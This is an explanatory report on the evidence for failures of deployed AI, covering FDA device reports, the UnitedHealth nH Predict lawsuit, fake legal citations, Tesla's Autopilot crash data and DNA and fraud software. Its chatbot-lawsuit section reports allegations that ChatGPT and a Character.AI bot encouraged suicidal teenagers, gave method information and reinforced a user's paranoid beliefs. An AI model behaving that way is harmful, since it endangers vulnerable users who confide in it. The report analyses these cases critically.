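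Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. That count is a poor estimate of AI failures. It may be too high because some software faults have nothing to do with AI, or too low because a nurse who reports a wrong reading may not know that an algorithm produced it.

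### What researchers found in the database

Babic, Cohen and colleagues published the first systematic assessment of adverse event reports on medical AI in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025). They linked 823 AI devices cleared from 2010 to 2023 to 943 reports, 91% of which were about malfunctions.

Two products, a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. The paper states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but this doesn't match its own table, in which the four largest product types account for 82%. By either figure, the reports are about a small part of the market. The makers of those products may be more diligent about reporting, so the reports don't show that their products are the worst.

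Many reports also lacked basic facts, and more often than reports on medical devices in general.

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 65% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The 65% comes from the paper's counts (610 of 943), although its text gives 73%. The locations are probably missing because they belong in a part of the form meant for hospitals and importers, and manufacturers file nearly all the reports.

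The classifications can mislead too. The only two reports classed as deaths concerned users of the Dario monitor, and both said the death was unrelated to the device. HeartFlow, which analyses blood flow to the heart, reported an injury after a false negative result, then traced the error to a human analyst. A platform for monitoring patients remotely would rank near the bottom by number of reports, with only two, but both said it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

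Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched for 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024 and found MAUDE reports on only 52 (6%), which suggests that the database misses a lot. An earlier study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, put the share of devices with adverse events at 5.2%.

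Ren and colleagues also looked at the 43 devices that manufacturers had recalled. MAUDE had reports on only 14 of them. Another seven appeared only in safety notices from 18 European countries, and 22 appeared in neither source. Some of the 29 missing from MAUDE may not be failures of reporting, because a company can find a fault in its own tests before it hurts anyone. The search may also have missed some reports, because it relied on company and product names, and openFDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* cautions that variations in names affect the results.

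Reports are still useful as a warning. Manufacturers recalled eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources, compared with 22 of the 826 that appeared in neither. An absence of reports is much weaker evidence that a device is safe.

Two studies of medical devices in general point to further gaps in reporting. One found that manufacturers filed only 71% of reports on time, according to MedTech Dive. The other examined summary reports, which combine many events in one filing. Kenner (2026) writes in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* that the FDA said it had ended the practice in 2019 but continued it through exemptions it never made public. About 11% of the summaries wrongly stated that they covered a single event, so nearly 12,000 events went uncounted. Neither study isolates AI, but 552 of the 903 devices that Ren and colleagues examined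 were eligible for a program that lets companies group some malfunctions.

### Why wrong predictions rarely become reports

A missed diagnosis by medical AI can be harder to recognise as a device failure than a screw that breaks inside a patient. When software misses a tumour on a scan, the radiologist may agree with it and send the patient home. The miss will be reported only if a doctor who finds the tumour a year later goes back to the old scan, learns that software had read it, and decides that the miss was a malfunction and not an ordinary limit of the test.

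The codes for device problems reflect the same history. In openFDA's counts for reports received from mid-May to early September 2026, "Break" appears 29,203 times and "Computer Software Problem" 9,388 times. The most common code, used 161,618 times, is for incorrect or imprecise results, which would fit a wrong prediction and a faulty sensor equally well.

Some errors can't be detected from a single patient. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The device is badly wrong, because about 80 should have it. But a doctor who sees one healthy patient has no reason to complain, since one in five people with that prediction should be healthy. Only someone who compares many predictions with later diagnoses can spot the fault.

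The same applies to a model that works worse for some groups. MAUDE has fields for a patient's age, sex, weight, race and ethnicity, but not for how many people in each group the software assessed. A model's accuracy can also fall when a hospital starts to treat different kinds of patients, and no single event marks the change. Doctors who find a tool unhelpful may ignore it, which doesn't count as a malfunction.

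Adverse event reports also have no field for the software version. If a company updates its model in March, a researcher can sort reports by date but can't tell which hospitals had installed the update. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes to a model's training data or to the conditions in which people use it.

### Health cases in incident databases and court trackers

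Other collections of health AI failures contain very different cases. In *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) found 19 entries on US health harms in AIAAIC, a public-interest database of AI incidents, and 12 entries in two lawsuit trackers. Two suits appear in both trackers, so the 12 entries cover ten cases.

Nine of the ten suits concern state benefit programs or health insurers, whose coverage algorithms are outside MAUDE's scope because they aren't medical devices. Neither TruDi case is among the ten. None of the suits or reported harms involved a claim against a doctor for a decision made with AI.

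This doesn't mean that AI harms more patients through insurers than through diagnosis. People who lose home care or have a claim refused know it, and many others may have the same complaint, which makes a class action possible. A patient with a missed tumour may never learn that software read the scan. Mansi and Riedl also found that most of the poorly performing tools for doctors were withdrawn after complaints, so those failures could end without a lawsuit.

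## Complaints and court opinions

The best-known lawsuit over a health insurer's coverage algorithm is *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which the estates of two patients filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleged that UnitedHealth used an AI model it knew to have a "90% error rate", although nobody had measured the model's error rate.

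Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealthcare insured him through Medicare Advantage, a private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. The insurer paid for his nursing home care from July 1 to July 20, then stopped because it said more days were "not medically necessary". His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later, according to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024).

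The plaintiffs blame nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, then predicts how much care the patient will need and when that care should end.

### What the *Lokken* complaint is made of

Lawyers choose what to put in a complaint, but some of the contents can still be reliable. The *Lokken* plaintiffs had denial letters, medical notes and rulings on their appeals. Glennette Kell, who joined the suit in 2024, appealed to an outside review organisation after UnitedHealth ended her nursing coverage. The reviewers ruled for her on September 27, 2023, but UnitedHealth had sent her a second denial the day before. She appealed again after a further notice, and on October 10 the same organisation ruled against her. UnitedHealth and the reviewers have their own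 copies of these documents, so a false account would be easy to expose.

The complaint also reproduces a sample nH Predict report from a naviHealth presentation. The sample is good evidence of what the tool produces, but it can't show that anyone used the tool to decide Lokken's claim. The plaintiffs allege that employees refused to give patients their own reports and called the information proprietary.

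Other allegations come from journalism. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth told employees to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the number of days the model predicted. Their source is an article that the health news site STAT published the day they sued. Anyone who cites both STAT and the complaint for that target is citing one source twice. A month later, other patients filed a *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against the insurer Humana. It also concerns nH Predict and repeats one of the *Lokken* complaint's main statistics, so the same caution applies.

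UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. It said it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions, the trade publication Healthcare Dive reported. It also said its medical directors make those decisions, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let part of the case go ahead. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) includes the 90% figure in its account of the facts, but only as the plaintiffs' allegation. Patients normally have to finish a long appeals process before they can sue over Medicare benefits, and none of the plaintiffs had. Tunheim excused them because they also alleged that UnitedHealth issues a new denial whenever a patient wins an appeal, and that it pays the few claims that get far enough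 to reach a court. He had to assume both allegations were true.

### Where the 90% comes from

The complaint gives the basis for the 90% figure in paragraph 38, where the plaintiffs allege, "upon information and belief", that over 90% of denials are reversed by the insurer on appeal or by an administrative law judge. They cite no source. They must mean 90% of appealed denials, because they also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

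*Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021* (Pollitz, Lo and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the 0.2% figure, but it covers plans that people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov, not Medicare Advantage. Customers appealed 90,599 of more than 48 million denials, or about 0.2%. Only about 2% of the reasons insurers gave for denials concerned medical necessity, the ground on which UnitedHealth cut off Lokken. The insurers upheld 59% of the denials that customers appealed and reversed 41%, less than half the share alleged in *Lokken*.

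Even if both of the complaint's figures were right, we could infer very little from them about how many denials were wrong. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials. Patients appeal 20 (0.2%) and win 18 of those appeals (90%). Assume for now that every appeal is decided correctly.

| Denials | Number | Wrong, if all unappealed denials were right | Wrong, if all unappealed denials were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
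| Appealed and reversed | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Appealed and upheld | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Never appealed | 9,980 | 0 | 9,980 |
| Total | 10,000 | 18 (0.18%) | 9,998 (99.98%) |

The true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. More generally, if patients appeal a share *a* of denials and win a share *r* of those appeals, and a share *u* of the unappealed denials are wrong, the error rate among all denials is

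*ar* + (1 − *a*)*u*.

When *a* is 0.2%, the overall error rate depends almost entirely on *u*, which can't be determined from the appeals. The overall rate is 90% only if the denials that patients never appealed were wrong as often as the ones they did. If the unappealed denials were wrong half as often, the overall rate would be about 45%, and if one in ten was wrong, about 10%.

People with a strong case have more reason to appeal, so *u* may be lower than *r*. But the plaintiffs argue that many patients are too ill to appeal or don't know why the insurer refused them, and those patients could have strong cases too.

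Better figures narrow the range only a little. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF, reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of denied requests for approval before treatment. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed denials. These figures put the share of wrong denials between 9.3% and 97.8%, and they cover all Medicare Advantage insurers and all kinds of care, whether or not an algorithm was involved. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* uses a separate set of insurers' figures and reports a reversal rate of 67% in Medicare Advantage.

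The assumption that appeals reach the right answer is also doubtful. KFF points out that an insurer may reverse a denial because the first request lacked documents, in which case the original decision may have been reasonable. A denial upheld on appeal may still have been wrong. Several of the *Lokken* plaintiffs lost their appeals, including Carol Clemens, who went home and was in hospital with a brain bleed a week later, according to the amended complaint. Her denial would count as correct under the measure behind the 90% figure.

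To estimate *u*, independent doctors could review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would give *u* to within about five percentage points, apart from any mistakes by the doctors. This would be an error rate for denials, not for nH Predict, which predicts how long a patient will need care. To measure the model's accuracy, a researcher would have to compare its predictions with patients' recoveries, including those of patients whose care UnitedHealth approved.

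The lawsuit may never produce that comparison. Tunheim held that federal Medicare law overrides five of the plaintiffs' seven claims, including those for negligence and unfair insurance practices. The remaining two concern the insurance contract, in which UnitedHealthcare promised that its clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The court could resolve those claims by determining whether people or software made the decisions, regardless of how accurate the software's predictions were.

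The case is due to be ready for trial in about December 2027, under the schedule set by Elkins (2026) in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*. The plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other patients as a class. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce a broad set of documents, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. In August the plaintiffs opposed the company's attempt to add a defence more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026).

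### Chat logs that families already had

The *Lokken* plaintiffs need UnitedHealth's files to show what nH Predict did in their cases. Families who have sued chatbot companies over a relative's death often had the key evidence before they filed, because the conversations were on the relative's phone or account.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her son Sewell Setzer III had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after months of talking to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Her complaint quotes sexual exchanges and conversations in which he spoke of suicide. The last exchange it quotes took place shortly before his death. He told the chatbot he could come home to it, and the chatbot encouraged him to.

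Character Technologies argued that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Google, which Garcia also sued because of its ties to the company, said it had no part in designing or running the app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, including product liability claims about defects in the app's design. She wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, so a jury will not decide whether the app caused Setzer's death.

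In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and his parents found his conversations with it after he died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did. They also allege that it gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help with a suicide note.

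OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It said the complaint quoted the chats selectively, and that the full history showed that ChatGPT directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help. It also said that Adam had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that he broke its terms of use by getting around its safety measures. The case was still pending in early 2026.

The two accounts of the Raine chats are compatible, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still give dangerous answers in the same conversations. The excerpts are strong evidence that ChatGPT wrote the quoted passages, since OpenAI could easily disprove a false quotation. They are weaker evidence of how it usually responded to Adam, because his parents' lawyers chose them. OpenAI had reasons to choose different passages, so an outsider would need the whole record to judge its usual responses.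 Even the whole record couldn't show what Adam would have done without the chatbot.

Some of the Raines' allegations depend on OpenAI's files. For example, the Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. A chat transcript doesn't show how the company's systems handled a message or whether an employee saw it.

In November 2025, seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in California, four of them over suicides. The next month, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself in Connecticut, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid beliefs about her. These cases were also pending in early 2026.

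People outside an AI company, even a user's parents, may not be able to get complete chat logs. In the Adams case, the estate had the conversations that Adams's son had posted online, but it alleged that OpenAI had refused to provide the rest. Garcia told a Senate committee in September 2025 that Character Technologies had withheld her son's final words as trade secrets.

None of these suits can show how often chatbots respond dangerously to people in crisis. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million it reported at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate is self-reported and measures how often users show these signs, not how often ChatGPT responds badly.

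### What 559 federal opinions are about

Researchers can also study court opinions in bulk. Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, searched GovInfo, the US government's online archive, for federal opinions that mention AI. They kept only opinions with the search term in the first ten pages, which left 727 as of the final search on April 25, 2026. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559.

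The team developed its categories over five rounds, reading ten random cases in each, and then had OpenAI's GPT-5 classify the rest. Two people checked a random 50 of the classifications. For dispute topics, the agreement score was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is good, but some categories contain only about 20 opinions, so a few mistakes could noticeably change their shares.

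| Topic | Opinions | Share | Typical dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in legal proceedings | 217 | 38.8% | Someone files a document written with AI |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24.2% | A company trains a model on copyrighted books |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15.4% | A company misleads customers or investors about its AI |
| Data protection | 43 | 7.7% | An app collects face scans without consent |
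| Harmful conduct | 38 | 6.8% | Negligence or deliberate misuse of AI injures someone |
| Justice and equity | 22 | 3.9% | Hiring software discriminates by age |
| Anti-competition | 18 | 3.2% | A dominant company uses AI to exclude rivals |

The two topics closest to what most people would call failures of deployed AI, "harmful conduct" and "justice and equity", make up 60 opinions, or 11%. Some of those 60 don't describe an AI failure. One concerns a company that allegedly used another firm's AI service without paying. The litigation over sexual assaults by Uber drivers is mainly about the company's duty to passengers. It counts as harmful conduct because Uber allegedly did nothing after a machine learning model flagged a ride as high risk. If that allegation is true, the model produced a useful warning.

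Failures also turn up under other topics, such as fabricated citations under legal proceedings, so 11% isn't an estimate of their share. Some consumer protection cases are about companies that exaggerated, selling "AI" that did little or may not have existed. Outside the legal proceedings category, 40% of opinions describe the technology only in general terms, so an engineer could learn little from them about what went wrong.

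The number of opinions also doesn't measure the number of incidents, because one long lawsuit can produce several opinions, while a case that settles early may produce none. The search covered only federal courts, so it would have missed the Raines' suit. It would also have missed any opinion about Tesla's Autopilot that used neither "artificial intelligence" nor "machine learning".

### Why the law decides which harms appear

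Yu and Hutson compared their results with the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports. They found that the harms people had documented differed substantially from those they had taken to court, both in kind and in frequency. The two sources define harms differently, and a single researcher matched the database's categories to the court topics, so small differences between the two mean little. But the broad pattern is plausible, because courts hear only harms that some existing law covers.

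Court opinions can give a misleading picture of the problems with facial recognition. The study found 25 opinions about biometric technology outside the legal proceedings category, and 23 involved privacy. Many such suits rely on an Illinois law that lets people sue a company for collecting scans of their faces without proper consent. Plaintiffs don't have to show that the software misidentified anyone. Someone reading only these opinions would think the main problem is how companies collect data, and would learn little about the wrongful arrests that came to light through police files.

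Someone who wants to sue over an AI failure needs a law that covers the harm, a defendant it applies to and enough money at stake to pay for the case. Class actions help with the money by combining many small claims, and the study found 37 such plaintiff groups. Even claims that reach court can fail on legal grounds before anyone tests the evidence, as most of the patients' claims in *Lokken* did because of federal Medicare law.

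Other harms may never produce a claim. The researchers had started from an earlier list of AI policy problems that included safety certification and the loss of jobs to automation. They found no litigation about certification and few cases about lost jobs. American employers can generally replace a worker with software without breaking any law, so the small number of cases doesn't show that people seldom lose their jobs to AI.

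Companies file crash reports on automated vehicles every month, yet these vehicles account for less than 5% of the opinions outside the legal proceedings category. Many crashes end in an insurance payment or a settlement before a judge writes an opinion. Intellectual property disputes, by contrast, often involve companies that can afford years of litigation. A growing number of opinions on one topic may mean that AI is causing more harm, or that lawyers have found a law they can use successfully in these cases.

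### Citations to cases that don't exist

Most opinions in the study's largest category, legal proceedings, concern people who filed documents written with AI. The best-known failure in such filings is the fabricated citation. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

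Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps the main database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, mostly fake citations. It had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels the details. The database also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which Charlotin describes as a judgment call.

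*Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) reports that about 60% of the 1,058 US cases at the start of June 2026 involved people representing themselves and 40% involved lawyers. The software company Vaquill AI found a similar split in the October data, in which 587 of 1,492 US cases (39%) named a lawyer. These are shares of known cases, and they don't show that people without lawyers are more careless. Those people may use chatbots more, or judges may check their papers more closely.

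The database's coding seems fairly reliable. A researcher at Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, downloaded 117 US entries involving lawyers and removed only three. Two involved people representing themselves, and one was a duplicate.

Fake citations in court filings are unusually easy to detect. A brief goes to a judge and to an opponent who wants to discredit it, and either can look up a citation in a minute or two. If the case doesn't exist, there is little doubt that the citation is wrong. Few people would risk punishment by inventing a case when it is so easy to check, so a fake one is strong evidence of AI use, which the person who filed it often admits. The judge may then describe the error in a public decision. A tumour missed by medical software is much harder to detect and to trace to the software.

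The count is still incomplete. A fake citation is found only if somebody looks it up, which is less likely if neither side has a lawyer or the case ends before the judge reads the brief closely. A judge who finds one may ignore it or deal with it at a hearing without writing a decision. Charlotin says his US coverage is particularly strong because American court records are easier to get, so the high US share doesn't show that Americans make this mistake more often. In Britain, a barrister's separate list had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

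The two American counts also show how much the search method matters. Charlotin's 1,058 US cases in June were almost five times the 217 opinions about legal proceedings that Yu and Hutson had found in April. His total includes state courts, which explains part of the gap. Yu and Hutson's search would also have missed an opinion in which the judge first mentioned AI in a footnote on page 12.

New cases have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had recorded 117 for the fourth quarter by late November, about two a day compared with four a day in the third. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, which is plausible, especially as use seems to be growing. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law students working at firms over the summer said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

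Some of the fall may come from delays in finding cases. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years. But the database had only 712 cases in total when Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* described it around the end of 2025. Charlotin probably found many of the older cases late, and if so, the counts for the latest quarters will also grow.

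AI's legal work may have improved less than a fall in fake citations suggests. A model may cite a real case for something the judge never held, or make an argument that harms the client. Checking that the case exists won't reveal either mistake. As models stop inventing cases, the remaining errors will be harder for judges to spot, and a count of fake citations will miss more of them.

Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". He may be right, but nobody knows how many court papers people write with AI, so his count can't give a failure rate. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explore whether software could check citations for the courts. If a court ran such a tool on a random sample of the papers it receives, it could estimate how many contain invented cases, including any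 that judges and opponents had missed.

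## What discovery and trials have brought out

Fake citations are easy to expose, but finding out what a car's software detected, or how a program weighed a DNA sample, usually requires files that only the software's owner has. In a few disputes, lawyers have obtained such files or pushed the owner into examining them.

### The data Tesla said it didn't have

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone during a call with an airline and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

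Some of the evidence against Tesla was never missing. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the company told drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without cross traffic, but the software let McGee use it on a two-lane county road. Autopilot locked out drivers who ignored its warnings to pay attention, but they could regain access by putting the car in park and back into drive. McGee was locked out 23 times in the three months he owned the car, including once on the drive that ended in the crash.

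The plaintiffs lacked a record of what the car had detected. After a serious crash, a Tesla sends the company a "collision snapshot", a single file containing its camera video and other data. Engineers can turn the snapshot into an "augmented video" of what the software detected and where it planned to go. McGee's car sent its snapshot within about three minutes, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*.

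The police were the first who did not receive the snapshot. David Riso, the highway patrol officer investigating the death, asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena. Riso testified that the lawyer said no and told him what to write in a letter instead. Tesla's reply did not include the snapshot. In June 2019 Riso took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence against it.

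Benavides's family sued in April 2021, and Angulo sued the following year. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the plaintiffs asked for the crash data and the augmented video from May 2023 onward. Tesla handed over some camera footage and logs but said it could not find a snapshot. It had searched its servers for two labels, one for the car's computer and one for the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent one.

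In August 2024 the plaintiffs got the two computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. They brought in a hacker, known online as greentheonly, who had long been recovering data from damaged Teslas. He told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what was on it. He objected because starting it up could trigger a software update and overwrite the deleted files. That October, he worked from a copy of the computer's memory and within minutes found the snapshot data. He also found the record that Tesla had received it. Tesla then admitted that the file had been on its servers all along.

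Tesla called this an honest mistake. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, said the company had been "clumsy" and told the jury it would never have hidden data that helped its case. The plaintiffs' lawyers thought too much had gone wrong for it to be an accident. Testimony from Tesla's Autopilot team suggested someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database.

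In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom ruled that the evidence did not show that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy the data. She called the failure negligent and ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and analysing the snapshot. She refused to enter judgment against Tesla or to treat the alleged defect as proven, partly because the plaintiffs now had the data in time for trial. The standard of proof for bad faith is very high, so her ruling doesn't establish that the mistake was innocent. Electrek still went further than she did by saying in its headline that Tesla lied.

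For anyone who relies on a company's answers in discovery, the motive matters less than the result, because an honest search that fails produces the same reply as a dishonest one. The reply here was wrong, and the plaintiffs could prove it only because the police had kept the hardware. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer, says a memory card in the car can serve as a backup when Tesla's copy is missing. But insurers often sell wrecked cars for parts. Greentheonly said that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

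### What the snapshot showed

In the video the jury saw, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. It plans a path straight through the Tahoe.

At 62 miles an hour a car covers about 91 feet a second, so these detections came roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before the impact. Hard braking from that speed on a dry road takes about 160 feet. If the car had braked fully as soon as it detected the Tahoe, it might just have stopped in time, or at least hit it much more slowly. A person who needed a second to react could not have stopped in that distance, but someone watching the road would probably have seen the junction sooner. The plaintiffs also said other log data showed that the car's radar detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, almost four seconds before impact.

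Both sides used the video. Smith said it showed that an attentive driver would have had plenty of time. The plaintiffs said it showed that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn McGee. Electrek reported that the data contained no "Take Over Immediately" alert and that the car's map marked the area as a "restricted Autosteer zone" (Autosteer is the part of Autopilot that steers).

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) replied that McGee had received one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. One was a message that cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. These accounts are compatible, because a general reminder to watch the road is different from a warning about an obstacle.

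The plaintiffs' lawyer said the recovered data showed McGee's hands off the wheel, while Tesla says he was holding it with one hand. Teslas of that period used the force on the steering wheel to detect whether a driver was holding it, so a light grip could go undetected.

The snapshot is still much better evidence than a police report or a redacted crash entry. It shows that Autopilot was on, so the remaining question about cause is whether the car should have braked, warned McGee or prevented Autopilot from running on that road.

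### What the 243 million dollars was for

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, according to Hoodline's *Miami judge tells Tesla to pay up in 243 million Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla's share was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. This was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

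More than four fifths of the award is punitive damages. The 33% is the jury's judgment about blame and does not measure how much safer a better system would have been. The plaintiffs had argued that Autopilot should not have been usable on that road, monitored drivers poorly, did not brake for objects outside its lane and came with inadequate warnings. The verdict doesn't show which of these arguments persuaded the jury, so an engineer can't tell from it what to fix.

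Tesla argues that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that McGee admitted he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. The first argument is relevant to whether the design was defective by the standards of the time, but it doesn't show that a better design would have made no difference.

Tesla also says the dispute over the snapshot inflamed the jury. After the jury had heard that evidence, Bloom ruled it irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt". One of the plaintiffs' experts told the press she thought the punitive damages were for a cover-up. If she was right, much of the award was for how Tesla handled the data rather than how the car drove. Koopman, who had not yet seen the trial transcripts, pointed instead to Tesla's marketing and to the fact that the victims had never agreed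 to use Autopilot.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed. In July, Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) announced a brief supporting Tesla, and a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main US business lobby, filed another. The Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending that summer.

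Benavides's sister and Angulo said Tesla had offered them a confidential settlement, and that they turned down "a lot of money" because they wanted the public to know what had happened. If they had accepted, a jury might never have seen the video. Tesla has since settled other Autopilot suits before trial.

### A hidden step in New York's DNA software

Unlike a snapshot, source code can show what a system does every time it runs, including steps that nobody wrote down elsewhere. Starting in 2011, New York City's medical examiner used the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) on samples that mixed several people's DNA, such as a swab from a gun. FST was a statistical program that did not use machine learning, but its results could help send someone to prison.

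FST compared two explanations of a sample and reported a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(sample | the suspect and others contributed) / P(sample | only others contributed).

A ratio of 1,000 means the sample is 1,000 times as likely if the suspect contributed to it as if the suspect did not. A ratio below 1 is evidence that the suspect did not contribute. FST calculated a ratio at each of several places on the genome, called loci, and multiplied the ratios together.

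In June 2016 a federal judge in *United States v. Johnson*, a criminal case in New York, ordered the release of FST's source code to the defence. The defence's expert found that the program left out any locus where the DNA variants found together made up at least 97% of those in the population. As Cen and colleagues explain, neither the published method nor the documentation revealed this step, and later work showed that the step overstated the likelihood of guilt.

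Leaving out such a locus can remove evidence that would help a suspect. Each person has two variants at a locus, so about 0.97², or 94%, of people have only variants found in the sample. A suspect who fits is therefore only slightly more likely to have contributed. But about 6% of people have a variant that is missing from the sample, and for them the locus can be strong evidence of innocence.

If the other loci give a combined ratio of 1,000 and the suspect's variants at the omitted locus give 0.05, the full ratio is 50, but FST would have reported 1,000. The program's actual formula was more complicated, and omitting a locus could also remove evidence against a suspect.

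Anyone with a copy of the code can run it again, so it is conclusive evidence of what the program did. To show that a particular person was innocent, someone would have to recalculate the ratio in that person's case and weigh it with the other evidence. The lab defended FST, which the city had used in roughly 1,350 cases.

At first only the defence could examine FST's code, under a protective order. The judge lifted the order in October 2017 at ProPublica's request, and ProPublica published the code. Lawyers for a New Jersey defendant cited FST when they persuaded a court in 2021 to grant access to the code of a similar program, TrueAllele. Courts have refused such access in most other disputes over DNA software.

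### Michigan's 62,784 rechecked decisions

After claimants sued and federal officials pressured the state, Michigan worked out how often its unemployment fraud software, MiDAS, had been wrong about real people. A system's source code doesn't show this.

The unemployment agency began using MiDAS in October 2013. The software compared what people told the agency with what their employers reported, and when the two didn't match, it sent the person a questionnaire. The questionnaire often went to an online account that the person no longer checked. If no answer arrived within ten days, the software could find the person guilty of fraud without anyone at the agency looking at the case.

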